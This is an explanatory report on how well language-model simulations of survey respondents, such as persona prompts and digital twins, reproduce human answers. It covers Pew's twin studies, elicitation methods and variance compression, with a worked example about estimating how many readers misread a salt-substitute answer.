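The simplest way to describe a respondent to a model is a *persona prompt* made of demographic labels, such as "a retired bus driver of 68 with high blood pressure". Many different people fit such a description, and models tend to give the answer typical of them. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the answers of two simulations correlated at only 0.26 and 0.28 with those of the real people they were meant to match, but at 0.55 and 0.59 with the average answer expected from people with the same characteristics. Real people's answers correlated with that average at 0.44, so the simulated people were more typical of their groups than the real members were. This may do little harm to an estimate of a group's average opinion, but it may hide the people who misread a text that most of their group understands.

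A *digital twin* replaces the labels with the recorded profile of one real person, usually their answers to earlier surveys. An interview-based agent instead uses a long conversation with that person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours. A language model then used the transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

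People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. Dividing the simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency gives its *normalised accuracy*:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation matched / share of answers the person repeated

In the original 2024 version of the study, the interview-based agents matched 68.85 percent of answers and the participants repeated 81.25 percent of their own, a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Demographic labels scored 0.71. A later revision of the paper used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and reported these raw figures, from which the last column follows:

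| What the model received | Answers matched | Divided by the 79.5% that people repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Earlier survey answers (a digital twin) | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

The digital twins did as well as the agents built from interviews. Shortening the interviews also reduced accuracy only slightly. The agents still matched 67.1 percent of answers after the researchers removed a random 80 percent of each transcript.

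A normalised accuracy of 0.85 means that the simulation matched people's answers 85 percent as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. A simulation can score that high and still miss every misled reader. Suppose the salt answer misleads 20 percent of readers, and 90 percent of readers would give the same answer about kidney disease two weeks later. A simulation that classed everyone as correctly informed would match 80 percent of readers, for a normalised accuracy of 80 / 90, or 0.89, while estimating that nobody was misled.

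The interviews may also help less in predicting what people take away from a text than in predicting their opinions. According to Park and colleagues, the transcripts stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A life story is less likely to reveal whether someone would notice a missing warning about potassium. In five economic games played for money, simulations based on even the richest descriptions predicted behaviour no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice.

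### Reading off the answer

Investigators also have to decide how to turn the model's output into data. For example, a model playing the bus driver is given the salt answer and then asked, "Can people with kidney disease use these products safely?" The options are A (yes, the misreading), B (no) and C (don't know). The table gives invented outputs for four methods.

| Method | Output for the bus driver | Misled readers counted |
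|---|---|---|
| One sampled choice | B | 0 |
| Next-token probabilities | A 6%, B 91%, C 3% | 0.06 |
| Verbalized distribution | A 25%, B 55%, C 20% | 0.25 |
| Free text matched to reference statements | "I'd give it a go. They sell it next to the ordinary salt." | 0.63 |

*One sampled choice* treats the model like a person filling in a form. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable words. At temperature 0, it would choose B for the bus driver every time. At temperature 1, it would choose A in about 6 percent of runs, if the probabilities in the second row are right.

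A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The investigator can read these *next-token probabilities* for "A", "B" and "C" without sampling any answers. This avoids the random variation in sampled choices, but some companies don't provide the probabilities, and a chatbot may begin its reply with "My answer is" instead of a letter.

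For a *verbalized distribution*, the investigator asks the model to write what percentage of people like the bus driver would choose each option, instead of asking it to answer as one person. The two methods can give very different results. In one test in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the same answer in all 200 separate calls, but when asked for the distribution, it correctly wrote 70 percent for that answer and 30 percent for the other. If 30 percent of readers misread a text, repeatedly asking the model to answer as one reader could therefore miss all of them.

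*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from a model, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys from the United States and Germany. Making the model choose one of the valid options worked best for predicting individuals' answers. Verbalized distributions, in which the model states how likely each option is, worked best overall for matching the spread of answers within groups. Next-token probabilities often did worst, and the preferred answer often changed when the researchers reordered the options or replaced their text with letters. Letting the models write out their reasoning first did not consistently help.

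These results favour verbalized distributions for estimating a misreading rate, though they concern political opinions rather than comprehension. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) object in *Speak vs. Know* that a verbalized distribution can resemble public opinion even when its top answer is not the one the model itself would give. On 37 percent of questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, the top answer differed from the one with the highest next-token probability. They propose mixing the verbalized and next-token distributions, which raised agreement between the top answers from 71.6 to 95.6 percent of cases but also increased the average distance from human opinion from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. That trade-off is reasonable for studying how the model behaves, but not for estimating how many people misread a text, where only the match to human answers matters.

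More importantly here, Liu and colleagues also found that the verbalized distributions were somewhat flatter than the human ones, with answers spread more evenly across the options. A model that does this could estimate that 15 percent of readers misread a text when hardly anyone did. The unsupported statements used to catch careless people on a human panel can also reveal this flattening. If the model assigns 15 percent to those statements as well, its figure for kidney disease means little.

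Consistent answers don't show that a simulation is accurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave the same 30 simulated respondents a questionnaire 20 times with each of 31 models. Twenty-three of the models were at least as consistent as real people who take a survey twice.

The number of possible setups also makes abuse possible. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) examines four choices: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the answer scale is presented. With only three options for each, an investigator could produce 81 simulated panels and publish the most convenient one. A company testing its own chatbot should therefore fix the setup before it sees any results.

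### Turning free text into a rating

The last method in the table lets the simulated person reply in their own words. Researchers at the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive developed it to predict how people would rate new products, and described it in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). They had 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal care products from 1 (would definitely not buy) to 5 (definitely would).

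They showed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product ideas, with a demographic description of each participant, and asked for a short written reply. A separate model converted the reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers did the same for five reference statements, one for each rating, and measured how close the reply was to each. In its simplest form, the probability of rating *r* is

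p(*r*) = (s(*r*) − s(min)) / sum over all ratings *k* of (s(*k*) − s(min))

where s(*r*) is the similarity to the statement for *r*, and s(min) is the lowest of the similarities. The subtraction is necessary because even opposite statements, such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to buy, have similar embeddings.

Suppose the bus driver's reply has a similarity of 0.62 to "Anyone can use these products safely", 0.58 to "Some people should avoid these products" and 0.52 to "I don't know who can use them". Subtracting 0.52 from each leaves 0.10, 0.06 and 0, so the reply counts as 0.10 / 0.16, or about 0.63, of a misled reader. But the bus driver didn't mention kidneys, and the number reflects small differences between similar sentences. Similarity is poorly suited to detecting a misreading that depends on the difference between "anyone" and "most people". A coder with written rules, or a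 second model that classifies the reply, would handle it better.

With GPT-4o, the method reached "90% of human test–retest reliability", although nobody took a survey twice. Maier and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the 57 products and correlated the simulated averages with the human ones. To measure how well one group of people could predict another, they split the human participants in each survey into two random halves and correlated the averages of the halves. The 90 percent is the first correlation divided by the second. If the halves correlated at 0.80, for example, the simulation would have correlated with people at 0.72.

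The figure therefore measures how well the simulation ranked the products, and does not directly measure how many people gave each rating. Suppose three chatbot answers mislead 10, 20 and 30 percent of people, and a simulation estimates 2, 4 and 6 percent. The correlation is perfect, although every estimate is a fifth of the true rate. Similarly, when the models in the study simply picked a number from 1 to 5, they mostly chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5, yet this method still scored about 80 percent on the same measure.

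The researchers scored the spread of ratings separately. GPT-4o scored 0.88, which means that the largest gap between the simulated and human cumulative shares averaged 12 percentage points. At the rating where the gap is widest, a true cumulative share of 15 percent could appear as 27 or 3 percent. Matching the spread did not guarantee a good ranking. When the researchers removed all demographic details from Gemini's prompts, its spread score was 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 92 to 50 percent.

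The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. They report that the simulations did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity. The study is decent evidence that a simulation can help a company choose which toothpaste ideas to test on people. Simulated readers might similarly help choose which chatbot answers to show a human panel first, but that would need its own test, because wanting a product is different from understanding a text.

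### Changing the text can change the reader

Adding a disclaimer to the salt answer may change who the simulated readers are, as well as how they read the answer. A simulated reader has only the characteristics in the prompt and whatever the model fills in, and the disclaimer is part of the prompt. Comparing misreading rates between simulated panels with and without the disclaimer therefore may not isolate its effect on misreading. The comparison works with randomly assigned people because a disclaimer can't change what they knew before the experiment.

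Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this problem with prices. They gave GPT-4o mini a description of a shopper looking at a grocery product, varied the product's price from zero to twice the normal level, and asked the model to fill in missing details. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired. In a real experiment, changing the price tag would affect none of these.

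The simulated shoppers also behaved implausibly. When about 1,000 people answered similar questions about 40 products, fewer wanted to buy as the price rose. In the simulation, purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

Gui and Toubia trace this to an ambiguous prompt. "The product costs $6" can mean that an experimenter set the price at $6, or that the shopper happened to find it at $6. In the notation of causal inference, these are two different quantities:

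P(purchase | do(price = 6)) and P(purchase | price = 6)

The "do" means that someone set the price independently of everything else. Without it, a price of $6 also gives information about the shop, the season and the competition. Models learn mostly from text about the ordinary world, where prices and circumstances are correlated, so they tend to answer the question without the "do" when the experimenter is asking the one with it.

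A model may infer from a chatbot's disclaimer that the product is riskier or that the reader had mentioned an illness. Suppose the model treats half the simulated readers as worried about their health without the disclaimer, and 80 percent with it. Suppose also that 10 percent of worried readers and 30 percent of the others misread the answer, and that the disclaimer itself has no effect on anyone. The misreading rate is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 percent without the disclaimer, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 percent with it. The disclaimer appears to reduce misreading by 6 percentage points, and a larger simulated panel would only make this false result look more certain.

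The investigator could check for this by adapting the first test with prices. Under each version, the model would fill in facts about the reader before they saw the answer, such as how worried they were or whether they had ever heard of potassium. If these facts differ between the versions, the comparison is unreliable.

Specifying the facts in the prompt to fix this creates another problem. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, the researchers started with 14 demographic details and added psychological measures in stages until there were 30 details. The simulation became more accurate at first, then less accurate. Similarly, a prompt that mentions a reader's kidneys could make the simulated reader think about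 them when a real reader would not.

To fix this, they propose telling the model about the experiment, which they call *unblinding*. Human participants usually shouldn't know what an experiment is testing, but the model needs to know that the price was random. Their prompt states the range of possible prices and explains that the customer sees only one and doesn't know about the others. A similar prompt for the disclaimer might read: "Researchers assigned each reader at random to one of two versions of this answer, identical except for a disclaimer. Readers did not know that there was another version. This reader saw the one with the disclaimer."

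Unblinding reduced the error of every model tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between simulated and human purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still large. Training the model on human answers about other products cut the gap to 13 points without unblinding and 11 with it. The unblinded prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what customers do, so part of the improvement may have come from the new role.

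Unblinding a test of a disclaimer also points the model to the one difference between the versions, and the model may then predict that the disclaimer works because people commonly assume disclaimers do. Simulated experiments already tend to exaggerate effects. Across five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with people and simulations, demographic personas overstated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the richest descriptions by 4.9. In one of the five, people showed no significant effect, but the demographic personas did. A disclaimer that people ignore could likewise look effective in a simulation, and a company that relied on the result might add it to the salt answer instead of the warning about kidney disease.

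## How closely do simulated respondents match real surveys?

Simulated respondents often get the direction of public opinion right but the percentages wrong. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared panel members' answers to nearly 300 survey questions with those of a digital twin of each member. The twins' percentages differed from the human ones by 12 points on average. Most of the questions were about politics rather than a text that people had just read. But a simulated reader has to interpret a text as well as answer questions like a person, so errors on ordinary surveys are a reason to expect errors in estimates of misreading.

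### A twin for every panel member

The human answers came from Pew's probability panel, the American Trends Panel. For three surveys, from January, March and April 2026, the researchers built twins of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 of the people who answered. Each twin's profile listed demographic details, habits such as religious attendance and internet use, and 71 further items from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 added a short "expert reflection" on what the profile implied about the person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered as that person, one question at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Each twin got the questions and answer options in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if that person took the survey in Spanish.

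Because every twin corresponds to someone who took the survey, an unrepresentative sample can't explain the differences. Pew Research Center acknowledges that asking a model to estimate a group's percentages directly generally gives more accurate totals, but it chose twins because they show which people and which questions a model gets wrong. It also ran Opus 4.6 on a low reasoning setting and accepts that newer models might do better, so a simulation could achieve an error smaller than 12 points.

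### What an average error of 12 points looks like

The abortion question is close to typical. In the human survey, 23 percent of people said abortion should be legal in all cases, compared with 13 percent of twins. The figures were 37 and 49 percent for "legal in most cases", 28 and 37 for "illegal in most cases", and 11 and 0 for "illegal in all cases". Those gaps average 10.5 points, even though nearly the same share of twins and people said abortion should be legal in all or most cases (62 percent of twins and 60 percent of people). The average gap was more than 15 points on about 28 percent of all questions.

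The errors were larger within most groups than for the whole population:

| Group | January | March | April | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 11.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 points |
| Republicans | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 points |
| Democrats | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 13.6 points |
| Black adults | 14.1 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 15.1 points |
| Hispanic adults | 12.7 | 16.8 | 12.3 | 13.9 points |
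| Asian adults | 12.5 | 16.1 | 11.9 | 13.5 points |
| White adults | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 points |

Some of the difference between groups may be chance, since the human figures for smaller groups come from fewer people. The total also looks more accurate than the figures for either party (here and below, each party includes people who lean towards it) because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) includes a question about whether the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in its conflict with Iran. Among Republicans, 94 percent of twins and 65 percent of people said yes, compared with 10 percent of twins and 19 percent of people among Democrats. Overall, 51 percent of twins and 41 percent of people said yes, so the error was 10 points for the total but 29 points for Republicans.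 The gap between the parties was 84 points among twins and 46 points among people. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, describe such exaggerated differences between groups as a general tendency.

The same cancellation could hide which readers misread an answer. Suppose a health answer misleads 30 percent of older readers and 10 percent of younger ones, and the two groups are the same size. If a simulation estimates 15 percent for older readers and 25 percent for younger ones, its overall estimate of 20 percent is right, but a company that relied on the simulation would direct its warning at the wrong group.

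### Answers that no twin gave

On many questions, nearly all the twins agreed while real people were divided. The table combines examples from the main summary and from Pew Research Center's chapter on diversity of opinion.

| Belief or behaviour | Twins | People |
|---|---|---|
| China's influence has been getting stronger | 100% | 62% |
| China benefits more than the United States from their trade | 98% | 42% |
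| At least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup (Hispanic adults) | 97% | 43% |
| Favourable view of Israel (Republicans) | 95% | 58% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 92% | 33% |
| India's influence has been getting stronger | 88% | 30% |
| Billionaires are bad for the country (Democrats) | 86% | 45% |

Several of these figures look like stereotypes. Following the World Cup is fairly common among Hispanic Americans, but in the simulation it was nearly universal. The figures for Iran and India are harder to explain as stereotypes, and Pew found no apparent reason for them.

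On 47 percent of questions, at least one option was chosen by no twins, which never happened in the three human surveys. On 77 percent of questions, at least one option was chosen by fewer than 5 percent of twins, compared with 27 percent of questions among people.

The most worrying result for anyone measuring misreadings is that only 1 percent of simulated twins said they had visited at least ten other countries, compared with 13 percent of Americans. A 12-point error is ordinary in Pew's study, but it could hide a serious problem. If 13 percent of readers took a false belief from a text, that could be enough to matter in deception law, but an estimate of 1 percent would give nobody a reason to investigate. This narrowing of answers, called variance compression, is therefore more serious here than the average error suggests.

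### Twins that know too much

The prompts told the model that real people can be ignorant or mistaken about facts. Even so, when an opinion question offered "not sure", the twins chose it 4 percent of the time and people chose it 16 percent of the time, according to Pew Research Center. The three surveys also included 13 questions with a factually correct answer, among them these six:

| Question | People who answered correctly | Twins who answered correctly |
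|---|---|---|
| Which right does the First Amendment guarantee? (freedom of the press) | 52% | 98% |
| What is a central focus of NATO? (its members' security) | 56% | 99% |
| Which country does Greenland belong to? (Denmark) | 63% | 82% |
| Which of these countries is not in NATO? (Ukraine) | 46% | 76% |
| Have NATO's European members been spending more or less on defence? (more) | 34% | 56% |
| Does the Constitution protect the press from interference by private companies? (no) | 33% | 30% |

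The last of these was the only one of the 13 that people answered correctly more often than twins did. Across all 13, people averaged about 54 percent correct and twins about 79 percent.

The pattern of the twins' errors matters even more than their scores. Twins that didn't give the correct answer almost always chose "not sure" rather than a false option. If twins answered the question about salt substitutes and kidney disease the same way, the estimated misreading rate would be close to zero whatever the true rate was. However, the quiz tested general knowledge, whereas the salt answer itself points readers towards the false belief. The twins' hyper-accuracy on the quiz therefore doesn't settle how simulated readers respond to a misleading text.

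The twins also did not always seem better informed than people. When asked how much they had heard about data centres, nearly all the twins answered "a little". Only 3 percent answered "a lot", compared with 25 percent of people, and only 3 percent answered that they had heard nothing at all, compared with 26 percent of people.

### A second model, and a second week

Pew Research Center also had GPT-5.1 answer the January survey for the same 6,700 people, to test how much the results depended on the model. GPT-5.1's average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1 overused options at the ends of a scale, such as "extremely", while Opus 4.6 overused those in the middle. For example, 65 percent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 approved of him very strongly, but Opus 4.6 estimated 46 percent and GPT-5.1 estimated 88 percent.

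Averaging the two estimates gives 67 percent, which is nearly right. But averaging helps only when the models err in opposite directions. On abortion, GPT-5.1 estimated support for a complete ban at 4 percent and Opus 4.6 at 0, for an average of 2 percent, when the true figure was 11. If every model tends to underestimate minority views, averaging their estimates won't correct the error.

Repeating a simulation is no better as a check. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research-centre blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarizes an experiment by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr on plant-based alternatives to meat. They ran the same survey in three weekly waves, with a sample from Prolific each time, and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. This gave them 11,648 sets of answers covering 123 variables. They then measured how well each kind of sample reproduced its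 own earlier results, with a maximum score of 1.

This score depended heavily on how the model generated respondents. When a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the average was 0.59. It rose to 0.75 when the model built the respondents one after another, and to 0.86 when it first invented a varied set of people and then expanded it. The human samples scored 0.87, so by this measure the best simulation was about as reliable as a human panel. But agreement between simulated and human answers averaged below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved it much less than they improved consistency.

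Pew's twins had the same problem. In both January and April, 46 percent of them approved of Trump's performance as president. Real approval fell from 37 to 34 percent over the same period, so the gap grew from 9 to 12 percentage points.

### Why other tests look more favourable

Some simulated results are very close to the survey results. Opus 4.6 estimated that 70 percent of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, and the survey found 69 percent. Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists 23 questions from the January survey on which at least one of the two models came within 5 points, including whether people had a retirement account and whether they worried about housing costs. Neither model did noticeably better on any particular topic or type of question, so it is hard to know beforehand which estimates to trust.

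Some of the successes occurred because pollsters had often asked the same questions before. Verasight, a survey firm with an interest in the result, tested several kinds of simulation. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was as much as 12.8 points off. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, recall that Verasight's first test came within four points on frequently asked political questions, but that the overall results hid many errors within subgroups.

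Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Pew had asked more than 120 of its questions before, and the average error on those was also 12 points. The error was about the same whether opinion had changed a lot over the years or hardly at all. Pollsters often ask about approval of Trump, yet the twins overestimated it by 9 points in January and 12 in April. Nearly all of that error came from Republicans, whose approval had dropped since early 2025 while their twins' approval stayed at 88 percent.

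Opinions about recent events are also hard to simulate, especially when the events happen after a model's training data end. In early 2026, when Americans were arguing about immigration officers who covered their faces at work, 67 percent of Republicans found this acceptable, but only 35 percent of their simulated twins did. Reactions to a chatbot's answer about a new product or drug might be similarly hard to simulate, since the model would have to predict how people react to something with little precedent.

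Elections suit simulation better, perhaps because past results are a good guide to future ones. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with same-day averages of real polls in 14 Senate races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points and the real averages by 6.4 (root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily). An error in the margin is about twice the error in one candidate's share, so the simulated polls were off by roughly 4 points on a candidate's vote and the real averages by roughly 3. This is a respectable result for simulation, although Verasight presents it as a defeat.

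*SimBench: Benchmarking the Ability of Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behaviors* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader measure, using a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers and choices. A score of 100 means that a model predicted the spread of human answers perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than assuming that every option was equally popular. The best model they tested scored 40.80. If assuming equal popularity missed the human answers to some question by 30 points, a model with that score would miss them by about 18. The models struggled most when asked to simulate a particular demographic group. Larger models did better, so current models may well exceed the best 2025 score.

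### Answers that sound respectable

People often adjust their answers towards what sounds good, claiming to vote more often and drink less than they do, particularly when an interviewer is listening. Survey researchers call this *socially desirable answering*, and language models do it too. In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a standard personality questionnaire. When the models saw enough questions to infer that someone was assessing them, they described themselves as more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, a very large change. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

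Researchers have tried to correct this by changing the prompt. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared four methods on sensitive questions from a long-running American election survey. Rewriting the question in neutral, third-person language worked best and brought the simulated answers closer to the human ones. Reversing a question's meaning had mixed results. Instructing the model to be sincere or analytical did not consistently help. Similarly, the answers from Pew's twins remained far too confident even when the prompt included a reminder that people can be ignorant.

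A simulated reader of the salt answer might say that it would check with a doctor first, because that is what a sensible person should say. The investigator could instead use the third-person approach and ask, "What would this reader conclude about who can use these products?"

Closer agreement with a survey is not always an improvement, because survey respondents also try to sound respectable. Suppose 12 percent of readers would stop taking their blood-pressure tablets after reading the answer, but only 4 percent admit it to an interviewer. A simulation that estimated 12 percent would be correct but would appear to be 8 points too high. Recording what people do, such as what they put in a shopping basket, gives a better standard for these questions than asking them.

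### Matching percentages without matching people

Researchers who report high accuracy for simulated individuals may be measuring something quite different from Pew's percentages. Suppose 20 of 100 readers misread a text. If a simulation marks 20 people as misled but picks the wrong 20, its total is exactly right, but it is right about only 60 individuals. A simulation can also be right about most individuals and wrong about the total, so the high individual scores that Park and colleagues obtained with interviews don't rule out large errors in the totals. Individual accuracy is also disputed. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study that found digital twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they represent.

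A model can get the overall share of people giving an answer right without simulating anyone. This is a problem even for an investigator who wants only the share of readers misled and might not care which individuals the simulation gets right. Doudkin demonstrated this in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, using questions that let people tick several options. He had panels of up to 500 simulated people answer the questions, then asked the same models, with no description of any person, what percentage of the population would choose each option.

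Across nine pairings of a model with a set of questions, the simulated panels had an average error of 12.39 points. Asking the model directly, without simulated people, gave an error of 6.27 points and was more accurate in all nine pairings. The panels improved when each simulated person gave a probability for every option instead of ticking boxes. With an adjustment for one survey that allowed only two choices, their error fell to 5.34 points, but they beat the direct question in only four of the nine pairings. Since a model can match a survey this well without simulated people, a good match is not evidence that the simulated people resemble real ones.

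The national results were all public, so both methods may also have benefited from the models having seen them in training. *synthetic respondents*, an online table of research on the subject, lists one study in which models' answers on Supreme Court questions were closer to their training data than to real respondents' answers, and another whose good results may reflect memorization.

To reduce this problem, Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow groups, each made up of people of the same gender, age band, region and education. He compared the models' estimates with a simple guess that repeated the national percentages for every group. The guess was off by an average of 7.00 points, the direct question by 7.47, and the better of the two panel methods by 7.65. Three groups and two models are too few to rank the methods, but the descriptions of people did not measurably improve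 the estimates. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in simulated panels, so this finding runs against his incentives.

A new chatbot answer is like those unpublished groups, because its misreading rate is not yet known and a model cannot have memorized it. Anyone validating simulated readers should use texts whose human results are still private, and compare the simulation with a simple guess, such as the average rate for earlier texts. Suppose earlier texts misled 12 percent of readers on average, and three new ones mislead 4, 8 and 24 percent. Guessing 12 percent for each gives an average error of 8 points. A simulation that estimated 2, 3 and 6 percent would have a slightly larger average error, 8.3 points, and would greatly underestimate how often the third text misleads readers.

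## Why do simulated respondents miss minority answers?

Simulated respondents miss minority answers mainly because a language model tends to give each described person the most common answer among similar people. If most retired bus drivers would understand the salt answer, nearly all the simulated ones will, and the few who would misread it are missing from the total. This narrowing of answers is called variance compression, and Pew's twins also showed it. A misreading is usually a minority answer in every group of readers, so compression can remove it almost completely.

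### Measuring the loss

Researchers use several measures of how much spread a simulation has lost:

- The *standard deviation ratio* divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers, roughly their typical distance from the average, by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and 0 means that every simulated respondent gave the same answer. Some papers compare variances instead. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so half the standard deviation is a quarter of the variance.
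- The *variation ratio* is the share of respondents who did not give the most common answer.
- The *share of unused options* counts the answers that no simulated respondent chose, as Pew did for its twins.

These measures can disagree. In the invented example below, 100 people and two simulated panels say who can safely use salt substitutes.

| | People | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone (the misreading) | 18 | 4 | 0 |
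| Some people should avoid them | 70 | 92 | 70 |
| Don't know | 12 | 4 | 30 |
| Variation ratio | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Unused options | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Panel B has the same variation ratio as the human panel, even though none of its respondents misread the text, because the ratio counts everyone outside the majority regardless of what they answered. Panel A's answers cover every option, but it is missing most of the misled readers found in the human panel. An investigator who cares about one false belief should therefore compare the share of each panel that holds that belief, and treat the general measures as warning signs.

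### Spread between groups and within them

The overall spread of answers has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups while losing nearly all the disagreement within them. Suppose a fifth of the salt answer's readers are over 75, and 60 percent of them misread it, compared with 7.5 percent of younger readers. The overall rate is 18 percent. A simulation that gave everyone their group's most common answer would mark all the older readers as misled and none of the younger ones, for a rate of 20 percent. The standard deviation of its answers would be slightly larger than that of the human answers, so an overall measure of spread would show no compression. But the simulation would miss every misled reader under 75, a third of all misled readers.

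Simulations of real surveys show the same pattern. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with the General Social Survey. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent among people and up to 67 percent in a model. The paper calls the simulated population a caricature, in which a person's group largely determines their opinion.

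Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked at agreement within groups. They sorted participants in a 2020 American election survey into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They gave each combination to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and recorded the probability of each answer to one question on abortion and one on unauthorized immigrants. They counted a group as near-unanimous if more than 95 percent of it favoured one answer.

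On abortion, 40 percent of the real groups were near-unanimous, compared with 80 percent of the groups simulated by GPT-4 or the largest Llama. The middle-sized Llama matched the human figure, and the smallest was slightly below it. On immigration, 30 percent of the real groups were near-unanimous, compared with nearly all the groups simulated by the three larger models.

The human percentages are probably too high because the groups were small. The survey data contained 6,475 people, an average of about 16 per group, and a group with one member is always unanimous. Larger human samples would have shown more disagreement, so the larger models' true shortfall is probably greater than these figures suggest. The middle-sized Llama's match on abortion is less impressive for the same reason.

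### How much spread survives?

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, lost even more. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used it to simulate the 2,012 people who took the World Values Survey in Singapore. They gave the model fourteen demographic details about each person and generated 30 sets of answers per person. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified.

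The simulated averages were moderately close to the human ones, but the spread was lower on every question. On average, the simulation kept 23.9 percent of the human standard deviation. Asking all the questions in a single prompt was faster and cheaper, and kept 22.9 percent. On eight questions, the simulated standard deviation rounded to 0.00. For example, every simulated respondent said that benefit fraud is never justifiable, which scores 1 on a ten-point scale, while the human average was 2.5. The simulation kept the most spread on the question about homosexuality, at 70 percent of the human standard deviation.

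The spread of the human answers may be slightly inflated because the data seem to include some codes for missing answers. The summary statistics list a minimum of −2 for every question, although the scales start at 0 or 1. Removing a few such codes would raise the percentages a little, but there would still be no disagreement on questions that every simulated respondent answered identically.

An illustration shows what this loss could do to a yes-or-no misreading. Score each misled reader as 1 and everyone else as 0. If a share *p* of readers is misled, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For a true rate of 18 percent, that is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. If only 23.9 percent of this variance survives, the simulated rate *q* satisfies

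*q*(1 − *q*) = 0.239 × 0.148 = 0.035

which gives *q* = 3.7 percent. That is well below the rough legal thresholds of 10 and 15 percent, so a company would see no reason to test the answer on people.

Even 3.7 percent may be too high. Lam and colleagues sometimes describe their 23.9 percent as a share of the variance, but they calculated it from standard deviations. The corresponding share of the variance is 23.9 percent squared, or about 6 percent, which gives a simulated rate of 0.9 percent. The table shows the rate a simulation would produce for other amounts of compression when 18 percent of people misread the text.

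| Standard deviation kept | Variance kept | Simulated misreading rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 72% | 12.1% |
| 78% | 61% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 49% | 7.8% |
| 49% | 24% | 3.7% |
| 24% | 6% | 0.9% |

A simulation would have to keep at least 78 percent of the human standard deviation for its estimate to reach 10 percent. No question in the Singapore study reached that level.

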